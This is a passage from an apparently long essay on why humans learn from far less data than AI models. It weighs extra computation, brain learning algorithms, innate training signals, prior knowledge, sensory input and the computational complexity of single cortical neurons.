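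Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further in using more computation to make up for less data. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter network on 100 million tokens, close to the number of words a child encounters. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps so that the network settled into one solution, left it and settled into another, and they saved a copy each time it settled. Each new copy also learned to imitate the one before it. At the end they combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the most useful copies. After 960 passes through the text, the combination did as well as a standard model would with 12.9 times as much data, or 16 times as much when measured by accuracy on three question-answering tests. These figures use a different baseline from Kim's, so they don't show that the method is three times better than Kim's.

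Larger savings require much more computation. After 256 passes, a plain ensemble had already reached a saving of about 10 times, and q0 had reached about 12 times. Training q0 for 960 passes, nearly four times as many, raised its saving only to 12.9 times. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found a similar pattern on 100 million tokens. With an earlier recipe, the best loss was 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and more computation made it worse. Adjusting the training settings for each network size and adding ensembling lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same computation. Ten times more computation lowered it to just below 3.20. So with good settings extra computation keeps helping, but each further improvement takes much more of it.

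Another approach is to have a model write new text based on the old. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a program finds pairs of similar documents in the training data. A model learns to write one document of each pair from the other, then writes variations on the whole collection, and the final model trains on both the originals and the variations. With 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens of training, these models beat models that simply reread the originals. Their gain in accuracy on questions was up to about 60% of the gain from having 20 times more real text. In a simpler approach, Xu and colleagues trained the network on both each passage and a copy of it with random words hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times more text.

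Models can sometimes learn from less data without using more computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of wordless patterns generated by simple rules on a grid. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one trained from scratch. Knoche accepts such cases but expects them to run out, after which each further saving in data will require more computation.

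A child is still far ahead of all these models. The best q0 ensemble correctly answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing scores 25%. It was trained on about as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard, though without a child's experience of sight and touch. Simple units and a lot of computation have reduced the data needed roughly tenfold in experiments so far, which accounts for a modest part of the difference.

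### Gwern's much larger networks

Gwern's proposal about enormous networks, mentioned earlier as a reply to the smallness objection, is also meant to get past this kind of limit. A learner's error can come from variance, meaning that the learner depends too much on the particular examples it saw, or from bias, meaning that it leans towards the wrong kind of solution. Gwern thinks that today's language models reduce variance by using enormous datasets, while human brains reduce bias by being far larger than their data seems to justify.

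Gwern proposes training a network with several trillion parameters on carefully filtered data for relatively few steps. The steps are large enough to throw the network out of whatever solution it has found, which he calls "catapulting". A solution that depends on memorised details shouldn't last long under this training, but a general one might. The network would perform badly until near the end of training, when it would begin to generalise. Gwern connects its forgetting of examples to childhood amnesia, people's inability to remember their first years. He would test the trained network on arithmetic, small images and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

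The experiments above test parts of this idea at a small scale. Kim, Xu and Mandal all used networks with more parameters than training tokens and discouraged memorisation. Mandal and colleagues also used repeated large steps to move the network away from solutions it had already found. Results improved steadily, with no sudden leap to general understanding. But their largest networks had only 7 to 18 parameters per token, so the experiments would not have produced the leap if it requires a million.

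Brains give mixed evidence about size. Gwern points out that a young child may still develop surprisingly well after surgeons remove half of the brain, and that chimpanzees, whose brains are less than a third the size of ours, often seem competitive with some humans in ingenuity. The Chinchilla formula is consistent with the first observation. For a network with 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁸ tokens, the size term is less than 1% of the data term, so halving the network would hardly matter. But by the same calculation, a network a third of the size would need less than 1% more data, so a chimpanzee should learn almost as efficiently as a person. Either the formula is badly wrong for brains, which is quite possible this far outside the range it was fitted to, or something other than size explains the difference between people and chimpanzees.

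### Practice in the imagination

Games provide a more dramatic example of computation replacing experience. EfficientZero V2, the game-playing system that Knoche would enlarge for driving, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. Before each move, it uses its learned model of the game to simulate what would follow from several options, spending most of the computation on the promising ones. It also reanalyzes old experience with its latest model and learns from the results.

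On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the agent's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. The mean depends heavily on a few very high scores, such as 112,000 points in Crazy Climber, where the human scored 36,000. The agent beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore, it scored 100 and the human scored about 70,000. Most of the games it won by a wide margin call for quick reactions and give constant feedback.

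EfficientZero V2 can still match people after two hours in more than half of these games without whatever extra computation biological neurons do. It consists of ordinary artificial units and starts each game without background knowledge, while a human player already knows what ladders and keys are for. Its failures seem to come mostly from weak exploration and the lack of that knowledge, which more complex units wouldn't obviously fix.

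The Dreamer systems go further in replacing real practice with simulation. In 2025 Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It learned to simulate the game, practised inside its own simulation, and became the first system to obtain diamonds without playing the actual game during training. Earlier systems that learned from recordings used a hundred times more data and did worse. Dreamer 4 needed records of the players' key presses for only 100 of the hours to learn most of how actions affect the game. Still, 2,500 hours is far more than most people need to find a diamond.

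Byrnes doubts that any of this helps to compare machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which played about 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and could have played the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. For people, imagined practice also takes the place of other experience, because someone playing chess in their head is mostly not paying attention to anything else. He accepts that replay and repeated passes are useful to an engineer who has plenty of computation and little data, but calls them "somewhat off-topic" for comparing people with current AI.

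His objection has force if people imagine things at about the speed at which they happen. Someone who was awake for 16 hours a day and replayed experience through all 8 hours of sleep would add only 50% to the day's experience. No amount of daydreaming at that speed could account for a ratio in the thousands.

A commenter replied to Byrnes that most mental simulation might be subconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than real events. The commenter also pointed out that people can plan in large steps. Someone planning a trip can imagine "drive to the airport" as a single event, so a few seconds of thought can cover hours of activity. Byrnes said he didn't find fast subconscious simulation plausible, and the commenter admitted to reasoning mainly from computer science, without much knowledge of the brain. Brain recordings, unlike game scores, could help settle how often the brain replays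 its experience and how much faster than real time it does so.

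## The view that learning methods and inherited structure explain the efficiency

Some researchers think people learn efficiently because of how the brain learns and what it starts with, rather than because of its size or the computing power of its neurons. They disagree about what machines lack. Byrnes thinks machines lack a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. Adam Marblestone, who once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, thinks they lack a rich set of training signals like the one encoded in the genome. Others credit what people already know when they meet a new task, whether from evolution or from years of experience.

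### An undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes believes the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. A model-based one also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer are also model-based, but Byrnes thinks the brain uses a version that nobody has invented yet.

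*“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain* (revised 2026) argues that more than 90% of the brain by volume starts out with no useful knowledge. This includes the cortex, the folded outer sheet that the paper considers the main source of human intelligence. At first these parts send out useless signals, like a network with random parameters. The genome provides their learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, but no knowledge of the world.

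One reason he gives is that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, although different areas handle vision, speech and planning. A single algorithm learning from different inputs would explain this. He also points to the cerebellum's granule cells, which seem to mix nearby signals at random. This is consistent with the finding that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the mixing is random, evolution can't have prepared later stages to use the results, so those stages must learn which mixtures are useful.

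These arguments concern where knowledge comes from and would hold even if brains learned slowly. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a more powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. The brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and humans have evolved little since splitting from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and computers. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and there are dozens of conflicting theories about what their layers do. Byrnes guesses that the undiscovered algorithm would run on a single gaming graphics chip.

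The cortex proves that efficient learning is possible, but not that its efficiency comes from its algorithm. If its neurons did a lot of extra computation, it could have the same repeating units and be just as hard to understand. Some readers doubted that the algorithm is so unusual. One, who had modelled the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex), thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer, the standard design for language models, does, and that machines mainly lack an equivalent of the areas below the cortex. Another reader noted that several other designs now match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that most remaining gains will come from scale. Someone else replied that the designs may share a limit because they share an approach.

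If Byrnes is right, the neuron's complicated machinery is mostly how a cell runs an algorithm that a programmer could write directly. Sutskever's unnamed principle would then be the hard part, and neurons would not be a further obstacle.

### Training signals from the genome

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone told Patel that AI developers mostly train networks to reduce a simple loss, such as the error in predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution built many specific loss functions, which switch on in different brain areas at different stages of development and so act as a curriculum.

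One difficulty is that genes can't refer to things evolution never encountered. Sutskever had told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Marblestone answers with a proposal from Byrnes, in which a small, mostly hardwired part of the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, has its own crude senses. This part can make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Another circuit learns to predict the flinch from whatever is active in the cortex. Eventually, the cortical activity evoked by the word "spider" is enough to trigger the prediction. The genes only have to specify the flinch and the predictor, and experience connects them to the concept.

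Such signals could save data by directing attention to what matters and by giving feedback long before any final success. Marblestone's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, gives several examples. In a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, a simple built-in detector for one object moving another helped the system learn to recognise hands, which then helped it work out where people were looking. Young songbirds memorise an adult's song and practise it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memory.

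Marblestone also cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as he would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. But the hypothalamus controls hunger and body temperature, and might need many cell types anyway. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. So brains probably have many training signals, but none of this evidence measures how much they reduce the data needed for learning.

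A built-in reward for reaching unfamiliar situations can make a game learnable without making the learner as quick as a person. Ordinary agents hardly learn at all in games where rewards are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind's Agent57, which added such a built-in reward to the game's own, beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set, but it needed billions of frames of play.

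Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone draws on, thinks few innate drives are essential to intelligence. In *Two Subsystems* (revised 2026), he suggests that the essential ones are curiosity and perhaps a drive to pay attention to people and language, mainly early in life. He thinks people can do without many social instincts, since high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and still understand the world. Marblestone accepts that language models have learned language without instincts such as making eye contact.

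When Patel asked whether the molecular activity inside neurons does more than a little code could do, Marblestone said he thought it mostly does not. For example, a neuron that needs to rescale all its synapses together may have to send a message to its nucleus and others back out, whereas a computer just changes some numbers. He made an exception for certain cells in the cerebellum, whose cell bodies seem to store the delay between two events. His view implies that someone who copied the brain's training signals could mostly ignore its cell biology.

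### What people bring to a new task

People might learn quickly because of their prior knowledge, even if their learning algorithm is ordinary. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much people rely on prior knowledge. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They changed how the game looked but kept its rules and layout the same. A separate group of 120 online workers played each main version without being told the goal.

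| What the version hid or changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces a player can walk on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What each object is, with misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Usable surfaces, and the likeness between similar ones | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Which blocks are objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues together | 20 | 40 |

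Many people quit the hardest version, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. If those who quit were slower than those who finished, the finishing time of 20 minutes understates the difficulty. Players explored this version almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising it.

People finished a smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 when the researchers removed the familiar cues. An AI agent with a built-in reward for curiosity took about 4 million either way. People therefore had about a 1,300-fold advantage with the cues and still had about a 600-fold advantage without them. The cues made an elevenfold difference in the larger game, but that game was too hard for the agents of the time, so the human advantage there is unknown.

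The players still had some useful knowledge, though, since they expected things to fall and the left arrow key to move them left. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they found extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The remaining 600-fold advantage could come from knowledge of this kind or from a better way of learning. Familiar assumptions can also mislead people. In another small game, people went straight to a princess and missed hidden rewards, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

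In 2021 Tsividis and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge by building a program that starts with general knowledge about objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need. The program isn't a neural network, and the games suited the knowledge it started with. Still, the result is good evidence that the right starting knowledge can produce human-like learning speed, at least in simple games, without anything resembling a complicated neuron.

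Neither experiment separates inherited knowledge from learned knowledge. People must learn what keys are for, but some of the more general assumptions appear very early. Dubey and colleagues note that infants treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. Both abilities appear before reliable object recognition and mattered more than it did in the game. But Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. Even newborn behaviour is hard to interpret. Some researchers thought newborns were imitating adults when they stuck out their tongues at them, but flashing lights and bursts of music have the same effect.

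AI's success with general learning methods doesn't show how much structure people inherit. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that one learning mechanism could work across vision, language and games while evolution still gave people a head start in learning about number, space and other minds. Convolutional networks, for example, learn by a general method, but their designers built in the assumption that every small patch of an image should be processed the same way.

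Inherited knowledge can't easily explain skills as recent as coding, but earlier learning can help people acquire them, just as training helps a language model learn in context. On this view, ordinary neurons could learn quickly after enough preparation, though that preparation also takes data.

### How much a child takes in

In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, for 16,000 waking hours:

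2×10⁶ × 10 × 5.76×10⁷ ≈ 1.15×10¹⁵ bytes

A training text of 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each comes to 2×10¹³ bytes, so the child receives about 57 times as much data.

Knoche revised this estimate. Koch and colleagues had recorded the output of guinea pig retinas in 2006, and from their results they estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so Knoche counts the second eye as adding only 20%. By age twelve, a child has been awake for about 2×10⁸ seconds:

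10⁶ × 10 × 1.2 × 2×10⁸ ≈ 2.4×10¹⁵ bits

The largest open text collections of 2026 have about 40 trillion tokens. A token is about four characters long, and each character adds about one bit of information to the text before it. Such a collection therefore holds about 1.6×10¹⁴ bits, and the child has received about 15 times as much.

Children no longer seem short of data if their sensory input is counted. Knoche argues that children learn most of what words mean from their senses and then attach the labels. A child who already knows horses and stripes needs to hear "zebra" only once or twice, while a model trained only on text has to work out the meaning from the surrounding words. But current models also train on images, and Byrnes points out that a fair count would include those too.

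His main objection is that people born blind have normal intelligence, and he says the same of deafblind people. He estimates that vision provides more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. If so, a blind child receives at most about a seventh as much information as the text collection contains, compared with 15 times as much for a sighted child, and still learns to reason normally. Knoche thinks the other senses together provide about as much data as vision, in which case a blind child would still receive much more than the text collection contains. The objection is weaker on Knoche's figures, but they still imply that a child can lose half the data with little effect on general intelligence.

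People born deaf also reason normally, given early access to a sign language. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn created Nicaraguan Sign Language, which Byrnes cites as evidence that children do more than imitate. A reader of *Foom and Doom 1* replied that simulated agents with random starting parameters also developed symbols with shared meanings in a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel. The agents' symbols were far simpler than a human language, so the children's creation of one still suggests that people bring a good deal to language besides the examples they encounter.

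The estimate of 15 also doesn't account for most of the repetition in what a child sees. The retina sends nearly the same picture from one moment to the next, and a child sees the same kitchen thousands of times. Knoche removed the predictable part of the text, but removed from vision only what the retina filters out. Counting the text at its full storage size of 16 bits per token lowers the ratio to about 4. If instead 14 of every 15 bits from the eyes were predictable, the ratio would fall to one. The estimate is a reason to doubt that children learn from hundreds of thousands of times less data than models, but it doesn't show that they learn well because they take in so much sensory data.

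### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes counts a full byte per base pair. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome therefore can't encode anything like a fully trained network, and any inherited knowledge has to be compact and general, such as a tendency to treat objects as wholes.

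Training signals could easily fit in the genome. Patel imagines a thousand reward functions, each one line of code. At 50 characters a line, they would take up 50 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the genome. They must need more space than that if Marblestone is right that each innate circuit needs special cell types to wire itself correctly. Much of the genome is also used to keep cells alive, and Marblestone told Patel that he didn't know how much is left for the brain. But the estimate leaves a lot of room, and a learning algorithm that the cortex repeats 100 million times has to be encoded only once.

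The same is true of a complicated neuron. The genome can describe a type of cell once, and the body can then make billions of copies. The genome's small size is a good argument against detailed inherited knowledge, but it doesn't favour a clever algorithm over complicated neurons.

### Learning rules modelled on the brain

If the brain has a better learning rule, imitating it might beat backpropagation, the standard method of credit assignment in artificial networks. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Training then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Real neurons can't easily carry out backpropagation, because the backward signals would need connections exactly as strong as the forward ones.

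Researchers have proposed many alternatives to backpropagation. In target propagation, each layer receives a target for its activity and adjusts its connections to bring its activity closer to that target. In predictive coding, layers predict one another's activity, and the network settles into a state with small prediction errors before any connection changes. In equilibrium propagation, the network settles twice, the second time with its output nudged towards the right answer, and each connection changes according to the difference between the two states. When Bartunov and colleagues tested versions of target propagation and a related method in 2018, many did well on handwritten digits but did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. By 2026 no such rule had matched backpropagation in training the largest models.

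This record is weaker evidence against a special brain algorithm than it seems. Most of these rules try to achieve what backpropagation does under the restrictions that cells face, so matching it would count as success. On a graphics chip, without those restrictions, the repeated settling or extra helper networks only add computation. The usual tests also measure accuracy after plenty of training, not learning from a few examples. In 2024 Song and colleagues simulated small networks that settle before they change their connections, and found that these could learn better than networks trained with backpropagation when examples were few. Nobody has shown that the advantage holds in large networks.

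Byrnes thinks credit assignment across many layers is difficult or perhaps impossible for neurons, and he doesn't expect the brain to do it better than backpropagation. He thinks random mixing in cells such as the granule cells lets the brain manage with simpler learning in one layer. The brain's advantage would then have to come from its overall design. But if the brain does assign credit across many layers, it may need the neuron's branches to keep incoming signals separate from error signals. In that case, the learning rule and the neuron's extra computation would be parts of the same explanation.

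If an algorithm, a set of training signals or prior knowledge could make simple units learn as efficiently as people, human efficiency would no longer be evidence that the neuron's extra computation serves learning. That computation might still help people learn, since a brain can use several methods at once, but only evidence from neurons themselves could show whether it does. Nobody has yet used any of these means to build a machine that learns as broadly and efficiently as a person.

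## How much a single cortical neuron computes

Most of what researchers know about computation in single neurons comes from pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. A pyramidal cell has a cone-shaped body with basal dendrites spreading out around it, and one long apical dendrite that rises towards the surface of the brain and ends in a tuft of fine branches. Thousands of synapses sit on these dendrites. Unlike in a point neuron, the location of the active synapses affects how the cell responds, and so does the order in which they become active.

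### Why dendrites do more than add

Electrical signals fade as they travel along a dendrite, so a synapse at the tip of a branch affects the cell body less than a similar one close to it. Excitatory inputs on the same branch also weaken each other's effect. An excitatory synapse opens channels that move the voltage from its resting level of about −70 millivolts towards zero, and the current through them depends on how far the voltage is from zero. If one synapse has already raised the voltage in its part of the branch to −50 millivolts, a neighbour that opens the same channels has a voltage difference of 50 millivolts instead of 70, and adds about 30% less current. Synapses on different branches hardly affect each other in this way. Carlsmith's 2020 survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that these interactions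 follow from the electrical resistance, capacitance and shape of the branches.

Other interactions let inputs strengthen each other. Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, channels that respond to glutamate, the transmitter that the sending neuron releases. At the resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the channel, and the ion leaves only when the voltage rises. Current therefore flows freely only when glutamate has arrived and other inputs have already raised the local voltage. That current raises the voltage further and unblocks more receptors. If enough nearby synapses are active together, this feedback produces an NMDA spike, a strong local pulse that can last for tens of milliseconds. In the model of human cells in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (Eyal and colleagues, 2018), setting off such a spike took about 20 active synapses on one branch.

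Dendrites can also produce spikes, using sodium and calcium channels. The cell's output spikes travel back into the dendrites, and if one coincides with the right input there, the cell may fire a burst instead of a single spike. Carlsmith cites recordings from 2017 in which the dendrites of living rats spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Local spikes are therefore common in working brains, but how much they matter to behaviour is less clear, since many findings come from tissue slices and some effects need particular patterns of input.

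### Exclusive or in a human dendrite

In 2020 Gidon and colleagues reported an unusual calcium-dependent spike in human dendrites, using tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. The spike is largest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and it shrinks as the input gets stronger. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, count this work among the first direct recordings from the dendrites of human cortical neurons.

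A dendrite like this can compute exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose that each active input contributes 1 to the sum:

| Active inputs | Sum | Simple unit, threshold 1 | Simple unit, threshold 2 | Dendrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Different weights wouldn't help the simple unit. To fire for either input alone, it needs each weight to reach the threshold. The threshold must also be above zero, or the unit would fire with no input at all. The two weights together then reach it too, so the unit fires when it should be silent. Early artificial networks had this limitation, as *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts, and the remedy was a hidden layer, a set of units between the input and the output. If f returns its input when positive and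 zero otherwise, three units are enough:

y = f( f(x₁ + x₂) − 2 f(x₁ + x₂ − 1) )

So the dendrite computes something that one ordinary unit can't, but it saves only two units. An engineer could save the same two units by giving the ordinary unit an activation function that rises and then falls.

Gidon's team recorded the spikes directly, but the XOR result came from a computer model, and nobody has shown that a living brain uses XOR. *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* reports that the same analysis showed other kinds of spike elsewhere in the cell computing simpler functions, such as AND (both inputs active) and OR (at least one active). A modelling study, *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (2026), reproduced the rise and fall of the dendrite's response by adding calcium channels, but found that XOR also depends on when the inputs arrive.

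### Imitating a whole neuron

A network that imitates a neuron gives a broader measure of the neuron's input-output function than any single logical operation does. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex. The simulation divides the cell into small segments and includes a dozen kinds of ion channel. They put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each segment, 1,278 synapses in all, and sent random spikes to them at changing rates. The simulated cell fired about once a second. The networks received only the incoming spikes and had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

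They evaluated the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

As a trial, they imitated a standard point neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit reached an AUC of 0.997. The layer 5 cell was much harder to imitate. Fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, failed at every width and depth they tried. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which slides the same filters along the recent past. With seven layers of 128 channels, it reached an AUC of 0.9911 and explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. The version published in *Neuron* in 2021 reports that five to eight layers are needed. Beniaguev had expected three or four to be enough.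 Most of the successful networks had about 1,000 artificial units, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*.

An AUC of 0.99 still leaves room for many mistakes, because only one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike. To turn the network's scores into predicted spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold that wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of silent milliseconds. That makes about two false spikes a second, for a cell that fires once a second. Some of these are real spikes that the network predicted a millisecond early or late, so the fit is better than the false-spike count suggests, though the network still doesn't reproduce the cell's output exactly.

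Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had with the receptors present. The weights on inputs to the tuft also fell almost to zero, which means that activity there hardly affected the cell's output.

Single branches were much simpler than the whole cell. A network with four hidden units could imitate a branch with nine NMDA synapses in a model of a mouse neuron. One of these units responded most strongly when synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The branch also responds more strongly to that order than to the reverse, and the network reproduced this difference even though it was trained only on random patterns.

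Beniaguev and colleagues also point out that learning at synapses would change only the first layer of the equivalent network. The deeper layers represent the cell's fixed machinery. A neuron could therefore compute as much as a thousand units while having fewer adjustable parameters than they do. Defenders of the neuron view need this combination to answer the smallness objection.

### The cost of the seven-layer network

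Carlsmith estimated how much computation the preprint's network uses. Each channel in the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps, and each channel in the other six layers combines 128 inputs over 35 time steps. For every millisecond of the neuron's activity, the numbers of multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) are:

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

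The total is about 9 million multiply-adds per millisecond, which Carlsmith rounds to 10 million. Each multiply-add is two FLOP, so one neuron needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Beniaguev told him that this looked about right. An artificial unit with 1,278 inputs, updated every millisecond, needs about 2.6 million FLOP/s. By this measure, one neuron is equivalent to roughly 7,000 such units, and a whole brain of these neurons would need about twice Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s.

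Much of that computation is multiplication by zero. Even at the highest input rates in the simulations, only about 16 of the 1,278 synapses received a spike in an average millisecond. A program that added weights only for those synapses would need about 70,000 additions for the first layer instead of 5.7 million multiply-adds. That alone would cut the total by more than half without changing the network's predictions.

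### A much smaller imitation

Beniaguev and colleagues called their result an upper bound, because there might be a smaller network they had not found. They released their data so that others could look for one. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes one with about a thousandth as many parameters.

A convolutional network has no memory, so it must reprocess a stretch of past inputs every millisecond. Spieler and colleagues designed a model that retains information from one moment to the next, as a cell does in its voltage and chemistry. Each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades over time. A small network with one hidden layer uses these traces and the current contents of about 20 memory units to calculate how the memory should change. Each memory unit also fades at its own learned rate. The model computes its prediction directly from the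 memory.

In a second version, the model first adds up the inputs on each branch and passes only the branch totals to the small network. All the models below reached the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had treated as good enough:

| Model imitating the rat neuron | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
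| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,104 |
| Smallest successful version with branches | 5,329 |

The model uses each parameter about once per millisecond, so the 8,104-parameter version needs roughly 20,000 FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, including the operations that make the traces fade. That is a thousandth of the earlier figure and about eight times what a simple unit with the same inputs would need. The convolutional network was so large mainly because it was badly suited to the task.

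The neuron is still more than a simple unit. Predictions were poor with fewer than about 10 memory units, far more than simple neuron models usually have, and they got much worse without the hidden layer. Simply adding the inputs within each branch was nearly good enough. This is compatible with the evidence that a single branch responds to the order of its inputs, because random input rarely produces orderly sequences. If synapses in a living brain tend to fire in clusters or sequences, the branches may do more than they did in this simulation.

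The version with branches also relies on information about which synapses are neighbours, and it did worse when the researchers scrambled that information. This is a fair advantage, since a cell's synapses do have fixed neighbours. The figure of 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s is specific to imitating one simulated rat cell to a chosen accuracy, and a stricter standard would raise it.

### Complex behaviour and useful computation

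Both imitations copy a simulated neuron, not a living one. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that the 2021 work compares one model with another, and that the real neuron might be more complex. Nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs along with its output. In a forum discussion, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* (St Jules, 2021), Byrnes similarly called the network "an approximation of an approximation of a neuron". For example, the simulation omits slow changes such as a cell storing information by altering which genes are active. The estimate has fallen as networks improved, but better measurements could therefore raise it.

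Even a perfect imitation would show only how hard the neuron is to predict. Carlsmith notes that a system can't necessarily do everything that the computer needed to predict it can do. For example, a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that predicts it. In the forum discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave the example of predicting where a leaf will fall. Calculating the exact spot takes a great deal of computation, but for most purposes it is enough to know that the leaf will land near the tree. Similarly, a brain-sized network might learn just as well with a crude version of each neuron.

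Kokotajlo eventually agreed that the 2021 result is weak evidence that neurons do more useful computation. If a single artificial unit could imitate the cell, that would have ruled the idea out. But he had expected the cell to be hard to imitate anyway, because most things in biology are hard to simulate.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, also objected to treating 1,000 units as an exchange rate. Beniaguev and colleagues didn't test how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial unit, and two kinds of device can each be bad at imitating the other. For instance, an artificial unit can output any of 256 levels in one step, while a neuron either spikes or doesn't in a given millisecond. If only the number of spikes carries the signal, it takes 255 neurons to transmit that output in the same time. Irving thought that a reversed test could easily reduce the estimate of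 1,000 by a factor of ten.

His other objection was that the ratio may shrink in larger systems. Imitating a thousand connected neurons might take far fewer than a million units, because details that are hard to predict in one cell may average out across the group. The 2021 paper measured only one cell at a time. Michael St Jules, who had started the discussion by suggesting that people might be underestimating animal brains by a factor of up to 1,000, eventually guessed about 10, based only on intuition. The parameter count of the leaky memory neuron with branches implies a similar ratio, about eight, for a single simulated cell.

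Byrnes doubted that most of a neuron's complexity does anything useful. He compared the neuron with a transistor. Even a rough physical description of a transistor takes three equations with 22 parameters, but in a digital chip it serves only as an on-off switch. His favourite paper on dendrites describes them as computing simple combinations of AND and OR. He made an exception for tiny animals such as microscopic worms, which have so few neurons that evolution has probably found a use for every quirk. But he thought the cortex runs a learning algorithm that needs clear, simple operations, which are unlikely to match all the details of a cell's behaviour.

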